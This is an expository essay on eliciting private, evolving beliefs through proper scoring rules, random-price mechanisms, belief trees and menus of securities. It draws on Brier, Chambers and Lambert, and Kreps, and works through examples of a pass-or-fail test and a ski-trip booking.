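# Eliciting private information that arrives over time

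## The problem, and how to pay for one honest belief (1950 to 1989)

Belief elicitation means asking a person how probable he thinks something is and paying him by a rule under which an honest answer earns the most on average. Experimental economists pay their subjects this way, and meteorologists and statisticians grade forecasts with the same formulas. The classical theory, which took shape between 1950 and 1989, deals with a belief at a single moment.

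Eliciting a belief is harder when the person keeps learning in private. An agent starts with a belief about an uncertain outcome, then receives information that nobody else can see, and only afterward does the outcome become public. The elicitor, who asks the questions and sets the payments, wants him to report at the start what he expects to learn, and later what he did learn. She can base his pay only on his reports and the outcome, because she observes nothing else. Chambers and Lambert gave a general method for this problem in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (2018; final version in *Econometrica*, 2021). Their method reuses devices that earlier authors had built for a single belief.

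### A test with three dates

Chambers and Lambert explain the problem with a small experiment, adapted from work by Don Moore and Paul Healy on overconfidence. An agent is about to take a test. Let x = 1 if he passes and x = 0 if he fails. Before the test, he gives himself some probability of passing, say 0.6, which is his prior. While taking the test, he notices how easy or hard the questions feel, and this is his signal. The signal is private because the elicitor cannot know how hard he found the questions, even if she wrote them. He then updates his probability of passing, and the new probability is his posterior. Finally, the examiner publishes the grade.

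The words prior and posterior mean the same thing wherever people update probabilities on evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a medical example. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is positive ten times as often for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result therefore raises a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1% (the prior) to about 1% (the posterior).

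For the pass-or-fail test, suppose the agent foresees two possible signals, with these joint probabilities:

| Signal | Pass | Fail | Total | Posterior for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test feels easy | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| The test feels hard | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | |

Before he sits down, he does not know which posterior he will end up with, but he thinks 0.9 and 0.3 are equally likely. This distribution over his future posteriors is his second-order belief. His probabilities for passing and failing, whenever he holds them, are first-order beliefs. In this example the second-order belief puts probability on only two posteriors, but in general it can be any distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1.

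The two posteriors average to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is the prior, and the same holds for any other numbers. The posterior after a given signal is the probability of that signal together with a pass, divided by the probability of the signal. Taking the average multiplies each posterior by the probability of its signal, which cancels the division. This leaves the probability of passing with an easy test plus the probability of passing with a hard one, which is the overall probability of passing. Statisticians call this equality between the average posterior and the prior the law of iterated expectations. An agent who updates correctly may expect his opinion to move a great deal, but he cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. His second-order belief therefore determines his prior, while the prior determines only the mean of the second-order belief and not its spread.

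### The quadratic score

Paying for a single probability goes back to weather forecasting. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) at the United States Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasters. He worried that a forecaster often finds it easier to analyse the grading formula than the weather, and so ends up "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a formula that would give forecasters nothing to gain by doing this.

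The obvious formula, which pays the agent more the closer his report is to the outcome, rewards exaggeration. Suppose the agent reports a probability r that he will pass, and the outcome is 1 if he passes and 0 if he fails. The elicitor pays him 1 minus the distance between r and the outcome, so he gets r if he passes and 1 − r if he fails. If he believes his chance of passing is 0.6, he expects 0.6r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2r. This grows with r, so he does best to claim that he is certain to pass. He would earn 0.60 on average by reporting 1, compared with 0.52 by honestly reporting 0.6.

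Squaring the distance repairs it. Under the quadratic score the agent receives 1 − (r − x)². If his true probability is p, then with probability p he passes and loses (1 − r)², and with probability 1 − p he fails and loses r². His expected score is

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the truth is the only best report. An agent who believes 0.6 expects 0.76 from reporting 0.6, 0.72 from reporting 0.8 and 0.60 from reporting 1. The penalty for a small lie is very small, though, since reporting 0.61 lowers his expected payment by only one ten-thousandth of a unit.

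Brier's own score adds the squared errors over all categories, so with two categories, rain and no rain, it is twice the squared error of the rain forecast. Lower scores are better. He illustrates it with ten forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another and says 0.3 every time gets 0.42. One who says 0.2 every time, following the long-run frequency of rain, gets 0.44. The difference of 0.02 is twice the square of the 0.1 by which the second forecaster is off, which matches the formula above.

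Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A scoring rule pays according to a reported probability distribution and the outcome. It is proper if no report has a higher expected payment than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. A flat fee is proper because lying does not raise it, but it gives the agent no reason to tell the truth, so the elicitor wants a strictly proper rule. The many strictly proper rules include the quadratic score and one that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, which pays the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the actual outcome.

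### Convexity, and why learning pays

All these rules have a common form. John McCarthy, the computer scientist, stated the result in 1956, the statistician Leonard Savage gave a version in 1971, and in the same year Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's characterisation with the tools of convex analysis. Let V(p) be the expected payment of an agent who believes p and reports it. A rule is strictly proper exactly when V is strictly convex, a curve that bends upward everywhere, and the payments are the ones that V's tangent lines determine. For a pass-or-fail outcome and a smooth V, the recipe is

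payment for report r when the outcome is x = V(r) + (x − r)V′(r).

For the quadratic score V(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), and putting this into the recipe returns 1 − (r − x)².

A graph of V shows why the recipe works. Choosing a report r means choosing the straight line that touches V at r, and the height of that line at the agent's true probability p is his expected payment. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the highest line available at p is the one that touches the curve there, and he picks it by reporting p. With the quadratic score, the tangent at 0.8 has height 0.84 and slope 0.6, so its height at 0.6 is 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72, the figure found above for an agent who believes 0.6 and says 0.8. Gneiting and Raftery also prove the converse. For any proper rule, V(p) is the largest expected payment the agent can get from any report. Each report's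 expected payment is a straight line in p, and the maximum of a family of straight lines is always convex.

Because V is convex, spreading out the agent's posteriors while holding their mean fixed can only raise his expected score. The early forecasting literature had little use for this fact, but it matters a great deal here. Suppose the elicitor tells the agent before the test that she will score the probability he reports after it. If he expects to learn nothing, he will still believe 0.6, and he expects to earn V(0.6) = 0.76. If he expects the signals in the table, he will earn V(0.9) = 0.91 or V(0.3) = 0.79 with equal chances, for an average of 0.85. If he expects to learn his result for certain, he expects to earn exactly 1. In general, the quadratic score gives an expected 1 − p(1 − p) to an agent who will learn nothing and 1 to an agent who will learn everything, and Chambers and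 Lambert build their first protocol on this difference. For cases in between, the gain from learning equals the variance of the agent's posteriors. In the example, both posteriors are 0.3 away from the prior, so the variance is 0.09, which is the increase from 0.76 to 0.85.

The quantity p(1 − p) thus measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the outcome. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at certainty. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals what some decision-maker loses by not being omniscient, and they show that every concave function that is zero at certainty is valid. Other strictly proper rules therefore have other measures of uncertainty, and which of two signals is worth more can depend on the rule.

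In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his 1956 paper had asked how to pay a weatherman so that he would report his actual probabilities and also run the experiments his client would choose if she bore their costs herself. The answer was to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather at the probabilities that held before any experiment. Once he owns the business, information is worth as much to him as it was to her. The side bet does not change this, because its expected value is linear in the probabilities, so learning does not change it on average. McCarthy added that Gleason had pointed out an error affecting the case of just two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue. The theorem that Gneiting and Raftery prove covers this two-outcome, or pass-or-fail,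 case.

### A score as a bundle of bets

A second way to elicit a belief is to ask for a price. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method*, set out to measure how much people value things, but their method extends to beliefs. Applied to the test, it uses a ticket that pays 1 if the agent passes and nothing if he fails. The agent states the lowest sure payment r he would accept in place of the ticket. The elicitor then draws a number B uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If B is higher than r, she pays him B. Otherwise, he gets the ticket.

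His statement determines whether he receives the ticket or B, but it doesn't affect the size of B, so he has no reason to misstate his belief. To an agent who believes 0.6 and cares only about his average payment, the ticket is worth 0.6. Suppose he says 0.8. The lie matters only if B falls between 0.6 and 0.8, when he gets a ticket worth 0.6 instead of a sum averaging 0.7. That happens with probability 0.2 and costs him 0.1 on average, so the lie costs 0.02 in expectation. Understating his belief also loses money, because he sometimes receives a sum smaller than the value of the ticket he gave up. Chambers and Lambert describe the method as a second-price auction with a random reserve price: the agent bids for the ticket, and if his bid reaches B, he pays B and gets it. The only difference is that every payment in the auction is lower by B, which he cannot affect.

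The lie costs the agent 0.02 on average, half the 0.04 it costs under the quadratic score. The two methods are equivalent. Averaged over all draws of B, the random-price method pays an agent who states r the amount rx + (1 − r²)/2. Doubling this and subtracting x gives 1 − (r − x)², which is the quadratic score. Since x depends on the grade and not on what he says, subtracting it does not change his incentives. The elicitor can draw one price and settle the bet at that price, or she can use the quadratic score, which amounts to settling a small share of the bet at every price.

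Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, extended this reading to proper scoring rules in general. He wanted to rank forecasters on their record, and his method includes as special cases both the proper scoring rules and every simple problem of choosing between two actions. In the test example, the agent is offered the ticket at every price q between 0 and 1. A report of r commits him to buy at every price below r and to decline the rest. If he passes, he regrets the offers he declined, each of which would have earned him 1 − q. If he fails, he regrets the offers he took, each of which lost him q. His score is the score of a perfect forecast less the sum of these regrets, and the elicitor may weight the prices however she likes. Equal weights give the quadratic score. Weights of 1/(q(1 − q)) give the logarithmic score, whose penalty for being certain and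 wrong is infinite because these weights grow without limit near 0 and 1.

In terms of these offers, strict propriety means that every range of prices, however short, carries some weight, which is the condition Gneiting and Raftery state. If the prices between 0.5 and 0.7 carried none, an agent who believed 0.6 could report anything in that range without lowering his expected score. The offers also show where the gain from learning comes from. With the signals in the table, the agent will end with a belief of 0.3 or 0.9, so whichever signal he gets, he will buy at any price below 0.3 and decline at any price above 0.9. The signal changes his decision only at prices in between. Adding up what it saves or earns him at each of those prices, with the quadratic score's weights, again gives 0.09.

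Chambers and Lambert trace the principle behind these devices to the French economist Maurice Allais, who used it in 1953 to find out people's preferences. The idea was also attributed to the statistician W. Allen Wallis. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how someone ranks a large collection of objects. She asks him for the entire ranking, draws two objects at random and gives him the one he ranked higher. A false ranking could leave him with the object he likes less, because any pair might be drawn. He also cannot use his answer about one pair to make up for another, since she draws only one. A reported probability works as a ranking of this kind. An agent who reports 0.6 gives instructions for the whole row of offers at once, and the elicitor carries out one of them. Azrieli and colleagues showed in 2018 that if one assumes very little about a person's preferences, every mechanism that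 makes honesty optimal reduces to a random selection of this sort.

### Paying in lottery tickets

All the calculations so far assume an agent who cares only about his average payment. Most people would accept a lower average for less risk, so a quadratic score paid in money distorts their reports. Suppose an agent found the test easy and believes he has a 0.9 chance of passing, and his satisfaction grows with the square root of the money he receives. Reporting 0.9 pays him 0.99 if he passes and 0.19 if he fails. He can narrow that gap by moving his report towards 0.5, and his best report is about 0.83. An elicitor who took that report at face value would underestimate how much he learned from the test.

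The remedy is to pay the agent in chances of winning a fixed prize. If the prize is $1, a score of 0.76 gives him a 76% chance of getting it. An agent who maximises expected utility (the average of his satisfaction over the possible results) then wants the highest probability of winning. How his satisfaction curves between $0 and $1 no longer matters, because he never receives an amount in between. Chambers and Lambert note that Savage credited the idea to a 1961 paper by Cedric Smith, and that Roth and Malouf, Grether, and Karni later used it in their own mechanisms. The idea also works with random prices. The agent then chooses between receiving the prize if he passes and receiving it with probability B, and he prefers the second exactly when B exceeds his probability of passing, whatever his attitude to risk.

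The method requires people to treat a chance of a chance as the equivalent single chance, and to see that an honest report gives them the best odds of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson report in *Belief Elicitation* that the lottery-ticket version of scoring had become the standard mechanism, but they found error rates above 40% when they gave participants transparent information about the incentives.

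### Two agents with one prior

Even an honest prior does not reveal how much the agent expects to learn. Chambers and Lambert compare two agents who both give themselves a probability of 0.5 of passing a test. Agent A expects to learn nothing about his result from sitting the test, while Agent B expects to know his result for certain by the time he finishes. Under the quadratic score, both report 0.5 and receive 0.75 whether they pass or fail. A different scoring rule for the prior would not separate them either, because an agent's expected score from any report depends only on his probability of passing, which is the same for both.

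Agents A and B would choose differently if the elicitor made another kind of offer. Before the test, each can take either $6 for certain or the right to choose, after the test, between a bet that pays $10 for a pass and one that pays $10 for a fail. Agent A will have learned nothing more by then, so the right to choose is worth $5 to him and he takes the $6. Agent B takes the right to choose, because it is worth $10 to him.

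The elicitor can also pay a second quadratic score for a probability that the agent reports after the test. If she keeps the two scores separate, honesty is his best strategy both times. The agent in the table would then report 0.6 before the test and, if it felt easy, 0.9 after it. She still would not know that, before the test, he had thought a posterior of 0.3 just as likely. If she asked him at the start for the whole distribution of his posteriors and scored it against the posterior he later reports, he would have a reason to misreport that posterior, because he chooses the report and his payment depends on it.

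## What a current belief leaves out, and what reporting a signal means

An elicitor who only wants the agent's current estimate of how likely an outcome is doesn't need his second-order belief. She needs it when she has to act before the outcome occurs but can put off part of the decision until he has learned more. Chambers and Lambert (2014) use a ski trip to introduce the problem in *Dynamically Eliciting Unobservable Information*, the working paper that became *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*.

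### A hotel room today or on Wednesday

It is Sunday, and the elicitor is considering a ski trip next Saturday. A hotel room costs $200 a night if she books today and $250 from Monday on. The day of skiing is worth $500 to her if there is snow and nothing if there isn't, and staying home is also worth nothing. The agent is a weather forecaster who puts the probability of snow at 0.5.

If she books today, she expects to gain 0.5 × 500 − 200 = $50. If the forecaster will learn nothing more during the week, she should book today, because waiting gains her nothing. On Wednesday the room will cost $250 and will still be worth 0.5 × 500 = $250.

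Suppose instead that he will study the atmosphere again on Wednesday and expects to revise his probability to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances. At 0.2, the room is worth $100 to her, so she stays home. At 0.8, it is worth $400, so she books it for $250. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.8 × 500 − 250) = $75, which is $25 more than booking today.

His current belief is 0.5 in both cases. If he expects it to rise or fall by d with equal probability, waiting is worth 250d dollars, so she should wait only if d is greater than 0.2. An elicitor who knows only his current belief cannot tell whether it is. She also needs him to report honestly on Wednesday, because the $75 depends on her staying at home after bad news. Without that report, waiting would be worth nothing to her, however much he had learned.

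Many commercial decisions have this structure. Chambers and Lambert mention airlines setting ticket prices, manufacturers choosing capacity before they know demand, and investors considering a project they cannot reverse. Economists study such problems as real options.

Experimenters have a different reason to ask for second-order beliefs. Suppose a subject's probability jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 after a weak hint. He may have overreacted to the hint, or he may have believed all along that such hints were strong evidence. The two probabilities fit either explanation. Chambers and Lambert point out that his second-order belief helps to distinguish them. If he had said beforehand that he expected his probability to end up at 0.1 or 0.9, he updated as he had planned, and his mistake was to overestimate how strong such hints are as evidence.

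### Why belief trees are enough

The forecaster may look at temperature, pressure and cloud cover on Wednesday, and the elicitor may not know which instruments he has. She doesn't need to know, because the same booking is best for any readings that lead him to a probability of 0.8. She can treat the probability as the signal.

When several dates remain, the same reduction produces a belief tree, which starts with the agent's probabilities for the beliefs he may hold at the next date. Each of those beliefs branches into the beliefs he may hold at the following date, and so on, until the last branches end in probabilities for the outcome. In the ski trip, the elicitor needs the tree on Sunday, and on Wednesday she needs to know which branch the forecaster has reached.

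Chambers and Lambert (2021), in *Supplement to “Dynamic Belief Elicitation”*, prove that knowing the agent's belief tree at each date is enough for essentially any decision problem. Their decision maker chooses an action at every date before the outcome, and her utility depends on all her actions and on the outcome. Her utility function must be bounded and continuous, and the set of available actions must be compact, as any finite set is. Even if she sees only the agent's belief tree at each date and none of his signals, her best plan gives her the same expected utility as letting the agent use everything he knows to choose all her actions in her interest.

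The proof works backward from the outcome. At the last date before it, the expected utility of each of the decision maker's actions depends on her earlier actions and the probability of each outcome. She therefore needs only the agent's first-order belief at that date, and the highest expected utility she can still achieve is a function of that belief. One date earlier, she averages this function over the beliefs he may hold next, weighted by his second-order belief. The same argument applies at each earlier date, back to the first. A signal affects the calculation only through the belief tree it leads to, so she can treat all signals with the same tree as one without lowering her expected utility.

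If the world has finitely many possible states, little more is needed. If it has infinitely many, the proof must also specify which sets of belief trees can be assigned a probability, because too coarse a specification could discard information that matters to her. Most of the technical work in the supplement's proof is showing that the standard specification is fine enough.

The result assumes that her utility depends only on her actions and the outcome. If she also cared about the temperature, a belief tree about snow would not be enough. The result also assumes that she accepts the agent's probabilities as her own. If she trusted the forecaster's instruments but not his interpretation of them, she would want the readings themselves, because two sets of readings that both lead him to a probability of 0.8 might lead her to different probabilities.

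### When the current belief is enough

The classical methods give the elicitor one first-order belief at each date. Chambers and Lambert also ask which decision problems she can solve with those beliefs alone. They consider two decisions, one before the agent's signal and one after it. His posterior is always enough for the later decision, so the question concerns the earlier one. His prior is enough for that decision only if any two second-order beliefs with the same mean lead to the same best first action.

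Some problems meet this condition. Suppose the elicitor decides on Sunday whether to book a room for a friend, who will go whatever the forecast, and on Wednesday whether to book one for herself. If her utility is the sum of what she gains from each room, she can use Sunday's probability of 0.5 to decide on the friend's room and Wednesday's probability to decide on her own. Such a problem is called additively separable. Chambers and Lambert prove that essentially no other problems meet the condition. Whenever the prior is enough for the first decision, the elicitor faces the same first choice as in some additively separable problem.

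To see why, let V(a, p) be the highest expected utility she can reach if she takes first action a and the agent's posterior turns out to be p. For two first actions a and b, let H(p) = V(a, p) − V(b, p) be the advantage of a over b. If the graph of H is a straight line, the average of H over the posteriors equals its value at their mean, which is the prior, so the comparison between a and b depends only on the prior.

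To prove the converse, that H must be straight if only the prior matters, suppose a and b are equally good, and both best, at some prior for an agent who will learn nothing. They must then be equally good under every second-order belief whose mean is that prior, so H must average to zero under each of these beliefs. Consider one that puts some of its weight on a posterior q and the rest on a posterior r. Moving the weight on q to two other posteriors whose average is q doesn't change the overall mean, so H must still average to zero. H(q) must therefore equal the average of H at the two new posteriors. This holds for any q, because we can choose r to make the overall mean equal the prior, so H must be straight.

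The argument needs one more step when two actions, a and b, are never best at the same belief. As the belief moves gradually from one where a is best to one where b is best, the best action changes only finitely many times, and the old and new actions tie at each change. Each of these pairs differs by a straight line, so a and b differ by a sum of straight lines, which is also a straight line. The argument assumes that there are finitely many actions and that each is best under some belief that doesn't rule out any outcome.

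In the ski trip, the advantage of booking today over waiting has a bend. Compared by the probability the forecaster reports on Wednesday, the two choices give:

| Probability of snow on Wednesday | Booked on Sunday | Waited | Advantage of booking on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −$100 | $0 | −$100 |
| 0.5 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $150 | $50 |

The advantage of booking over waiting is $50 at a posterior of 0.5, but it averages −$25 across posteriors of 0.2 and 0.8. It is not linear in the posterior because an elicitor who has waited can still stay at home for free, while one who has booked has already spent her $200. In an additively separable problem, the first action cannot affect the later options in this way or change their relative values. Any budget that has to cover both dates also violates additive separability.

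Chambers and Lambert call the problems that current beliefs can solve a degenerate class. That description is fair, but the condition is demanding, since the prior has to be enough for every second-order belief the agent might hold. When a problem fails the condition, the prior may still lead to the right choice in a particular case, as it does in the ski trip when the forecaster expects their belief to move by less than 0.2, but the elicitor wouldn't know when that was so.

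### Signals that no payment can separate

An elicitor could go beyond a belief tree and ask the agent to describe his whole information structure, meaning every signal he might receive and its joint distribution with the outcome. Later, she could ask him which signal he received. But she cannot give him a strict incentive to report all of this accurately.

Names are the simplest obstacle. In the earlier example of the pass-or-fail test, the agent expected a posterior of 0.9 if the test felt easy and 0.3 if it felt hard. If he swaps the words "easy" and "hard" from the start and uses them consistently, the elicitor still obtains the right posteriors with the right probabilities. Irrelevant detail is another obstacle. Suppose the agent also notices whether the exam room is warm or cold when the test feels easy:

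| Signal | Pass | Fail | Total | Posterior for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, warm room | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| Easy test, cold room | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Hard test | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

He now has three signals instead of two, but he still expects his chance of passing to be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability. Payments that depend on his reports and the grade cannot make him reveal the room's temperature. If the test felt easy, he gives himself a 0.9 chance of passing whether the room is warm or cold, so each report has the same expected payment in both cases. If "warm" were his only best answer in a warm room, it would also be his only best answer in a cold one.

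Chambers and Lambert therefore treat two information structures as equivalent if they lead to the same belief trees, and they require the agent to be truthful only up to this equivalence. In the supplement, the agent declares a full information structure and then keeps his beliefs up to date. There, they require that complete honesty be optimal and that any other optimal strategy give the elicitor the same belief trees at every date. Reporting a signal truthfully then means reporting how it changes the agent's present belief and the beliefs he expects to hold later.

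The timing of those later beliefs also matters. One forecaster may expect her belief to move to 0.2 or 0.8 on Tuesday, while another expects the same change on Friday. Their information structures are not equivalent, and an elicitor whose hotel will be full by Thursday would treat them differently.

A signal can matter even if it doesn't change the agent's current probability. Chambers and Lambert give an example with two signals. The agent starts at 0.5 and is still at 0.5 after the first signal, but he learns whether the second will move him slightly, to 0.45 or 0.55, or a long way, to 0.1 or 0.9. In both cases, up and down are equally likely. Before the first signal, he is uncertain which second-order belief he will hold, and his probabilities for these beliefs form a third-order belief.

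Suppose the skier's forecaster receives such a signal on Sunday morning, before she decides about the room. If he learns that Wednesday's study will move his probability of snow only slightly, to 0.45 or 0.55, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.55 × 500 − 250) = $12.50, and she should take the $50 from booking. If he learns that it will move his probability to 0.1 or 0.9, waiting is worth $100, and she should wait. A scoring rule for the probability of snow would elicit the same 0.5 in both cases. Unlike the temperature of the exam room, this signal changes the belief tree, so the right payments can elicit it.

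### What payments can elicit depends on what the elicitor observes

*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly what payments can elicit from an agent who reports only once. The agent has a belief about a quantity that the elicitor may never see. After the agent reports, the elicitor observes data whose distribution depends on that quantity. The most she can elicit is the agent's belief about the data. If two beliefs predict the data in the same way, every report has the same expected payment under both, so no payment rule can separate them. If they predict the data differently, a strictly proper score on the data separates them.

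In the leading example, a drug company has estimated the share of patients on whom its drug works, and a regulator can run a small trial of her own. If she treats one patient, a company that is certain the share is 0.5 expects the patient to respond with probability 0.5, and so does a company that thinks 0.1 and 0.9 are equally likely. Payments based on that patient's response can therefore elicit only the mean. If she treats two patients, the first company puts the chance that both respond at 0.5² = 0.25, and the second puts it at (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.41, so she can elicit the variance as well. She cannot elicit the median or the most likely value with any finite number of patients.

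The amount of data matters less than how it relates to the unknown quantity. Azrieli and colleagues also consider an analyst with a belief about how many tanks an army owns. The tanks are numbered from 1 upward, and the elicitor will see the number of one tank picked at random, which is enough to elicit the analyst's entire belief. One bet pays 1 if the number is 1, loses 1 if it is 2, and otherwise pays nothing. If the army has one tank, the bet pays 1 for certain. If it has more, numbers 1 and 2 are equally likely, so the bet is worth zero on average. The bet's expected value is therefore the analyst's probability that there is exactly one tank. Similar bets give his probability that there are at most two tanks, at most three, and so on.

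The theorem also covers the two agents who shared a prior of 0.5 on the pass-or-fail test. An agent's future posterior takes the place of the drug's success rate, and his grade takes the place of the one patient, so payments for a single early report can elicit only the mean of that posterior. The regulator could learn more by treating another patient, but the agent takes the test only once. The elicitor can instead have him report or choose again after he receives the signal. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents who report once, and all protocols that elicit whole belief trees rely on these later reports or choices.

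The elicitor can also use an imperfect record of the outcome. Azrieli and colleagues compare their ranking of data with the standard one, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell and counts one source of data as worse than another if it is the other with noise added. A source that is better in Blackwell's sense always lets the elicitor elicit at least as much. The converse is false, because some noise makes data less useful for learning without reducing what payments can elicit. For example, suppose the examiner's office records one grade in ten wrongly, at random, and the agent knows this. If his chance of passing is p, his chance of a recorded pass is 0.1 + 0.8p. The elicitor can score his prediction of the recorded grade and calculate p from it. A misreport costs him only 0.8² = 0.64 times as much as it would with a perfect record, so she needs larger payments to keep the incentive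 as strong.

### When the elicitor sees the signal too

If the elicitor can observe the signal herself, an ordinary scoring rule is enough. In the original example, suppose she can tell whether the agent found the test easy or hard. Before the test, she asks him for the probabilities of the four combinations of easy or hard with pass or fail. Afterward, she pays him by a strictly proper score for whichever combination occurred. His honest answers are the four joint probabilities given for that example, and from these she can calculate his second-order belief. If she sees that he found the test easy, she knows his posterior should be 0.9 without asking him again.

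Chambers and Lambert use this case to explain why they study the harder case. In Azrieli and colleagues' terms, the elicitor's data now consist of both the signal and the grade, so she can elicit the agent's belief about the pair. He can't influence these data, though he could if she relied on his own report of the signal.

This shortcut works only if she sees everything in the signal that affects his belief. Experimenters often see only part of it. In a repeated game, for instance, they can record an opponent's move but not what the subject infers from it. The shortcut also assumes that the agent updates correctly, so an experimenter testing whether people do would still have to ask for the posterior.

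In such intermediate cases, the elicitor can use a protocol designed for private signals and base the payments only on the agent's reports and the outcome. Chambers and Lambert note that honesty remains the agent's only best response. But their result that every protocol that works is close to one of theirs no longer holds, because an elicitor who sees part of the signal can also make the payments depend on that part.

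## How options chosen in advance reveal expected learning (1979 to 2016)

Someone will pay to keep a choice open if he expects to learn something useful before making it, but not if he expects to learn nothing. An elicitor who cannot see an agent's signal can therefore gauge how useful he expects the signal to be. Before it arrives, she offers him a choice that he can make afterward, and finds out what he would give up to have that choice.

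### What a later choice is worth

The offer to Agents A and B, of $6 for certain or a later choice between the two $10 bets, works this way. If P is an agent's posterior, he will pick the bet that is more likely to pay, so before the test the later choice is worth

10 × E[max(P, 1 − P)],

where E stands for the average over the posteriors he expects. That is $5 for Agent A, whose posterior will stay at 0.5, and $10 for Agent B, whose posterior will be 0 or 1, so any sure payment in between would separate them.

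Most agents fall in between. If an agent expects his probability to move up or down from 0.5 by d with equal chances, the later choice is worth 5 + 10d dollars, so he takes the $6 when d is below 0.1. The agent who expects a posterior of 0.9 or 0.3 values the later choice at $8. If he had to pick his bet before the test, he would bet on a pass and expect $6, so waiting is worth $2 to him.

A single price cannot describe a whole distribution, though. Suppose Agent C expects to end at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chances, while Agent D expects a 0.6 chance of learning his result for certain and a 0.4 chance of learning nothing. Both start at 0.5 and value the later choice at $8, even though only D might become certain.

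Another offer separates C and D. A security is a payment that depends on the outcome, and a menu is a set of securities from which the agent must pick one by a given date. Suppose a menu contains a ticket that pays $1 if he passes and a sure payment of B dollars. He will take the ticket if P turns out to exceed B, so the menu is worth E[max(B, P)]. With B at 20 cents, it is worth 50 cents to C and 56 cents to D. If the elicitor offers 53 cents for certain in place of the menu, C accepts and D refuses. Chambers and Lambert show that a choice of this kind exists for any two different second-order beliefs. The elicitor finds a menu that the two agents value differently and offers, in its place, a sure payment halfway between the two values.

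Such a menu always exists because of what happens when B rises by a small amount. The agent gains from the rise only if he ends up taking the sure payment, which he does when his posterior is below B. The slope of the menu's value, as B increases, is therefore the probability that his posterior will be at most B. Two agents who valued the menu equally at every B would have the same slopes, and so the same second-order belief. For the agent who expects 0.9 or 0.3, the values are:

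| Sure payment B | Value of the menu | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.45 + 0.5B | 0.5 |
| 0.9 to 1 | B | 1 |

The slope rises by 0.5 at 0.3 and again at 0.9. These two points are his possible posteriors, and 0.5 is the probability he gives each one.

These values assume the agent cares only about his average payment. If his satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, he takes the $6 unless d is above about 0.275, and an elicitor who ignored this would underestimate how much he expects to learn. Paying him in chances of winning a fixed prize removes the problem here too.

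### From uncertain tastes to uncertain beliefs

David Kreps formalized such choices in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979). His decision maker ranks menus now and picks an item from one of them later, like a diner who books a restaurant in the morning without knowing what he will want to eat at night. Kreps assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains, and that items that add no benefit to a menu also add none to a larger menu containing it. Anyone whose ranking meets these conditions behaves as if he were uncertain about his future tastes and valued each menu by adding up the value of its best item under each possible taste.

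A diner's ranking of menus does not reveal how likely he thinks each future taste is. A diner with a 0.5 chance of craving fish and a diner with a 0.25 chance of craving it twice as much would pay the same to have fish on the menu. Later work that replaced Kreps's items with lotteries could also identify probabilities and intensities only in combination.

The ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs may change, rather than his tastes. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues 2013, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2014) studies a person who ranks menus of securities, may then learn something, and then picks a security from his menu. An observer sees only the ranking. Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues prove that the ranking meets six conditions exactly when the person behaves as if he held a second-order belief and valued each menu at the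 average value of its best security under each posterior he expects. They also prove that only one second-order belief fits, because $10 is worth the same to him whatever he has learned, so a higher intensity cannot make up for a lower probability.

Three of the conditions are routine. He can rank all menus consistently, his ranking has no sudden jumps, and he isn't indifferent between everything. The fourth, independence, requires that if he prefers one menu to another, he still prefers it after the observer mixes both with a third menu in the same proportions. The fifth is Kreps's condition that larger menus are never worse. The sixth is that adding a security to a menu makes no difference if the menu already has one that pays at least as much in every outcome. For the model to apply, the observer must also know how the person values money. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest meeting this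 requirement by having the securities pay in chances of winning the better of two prizes, as elicitors do with scoring rules.

They illustrate the idea with three securities. One pays 1 in the first of two states, one pays 1 in the second, and one pays 0.75 in both. Let the states be a pass and a fail. Someone with the sure 0.75 gains from adding the two bets only if his posterior may end above 0.75 or below 0.25. Someone with the two bets gains from adding the sure payment only if his posterior may end between those numbers. The agent who expects a posterior of 0.9 or 0.3 values the sure payment alone at 0.75, the two bets at 0.80 and all three at 0.825. Both additions raise the value, so he expects that the test may leave him either fairly sure of the result or in doubt about it.

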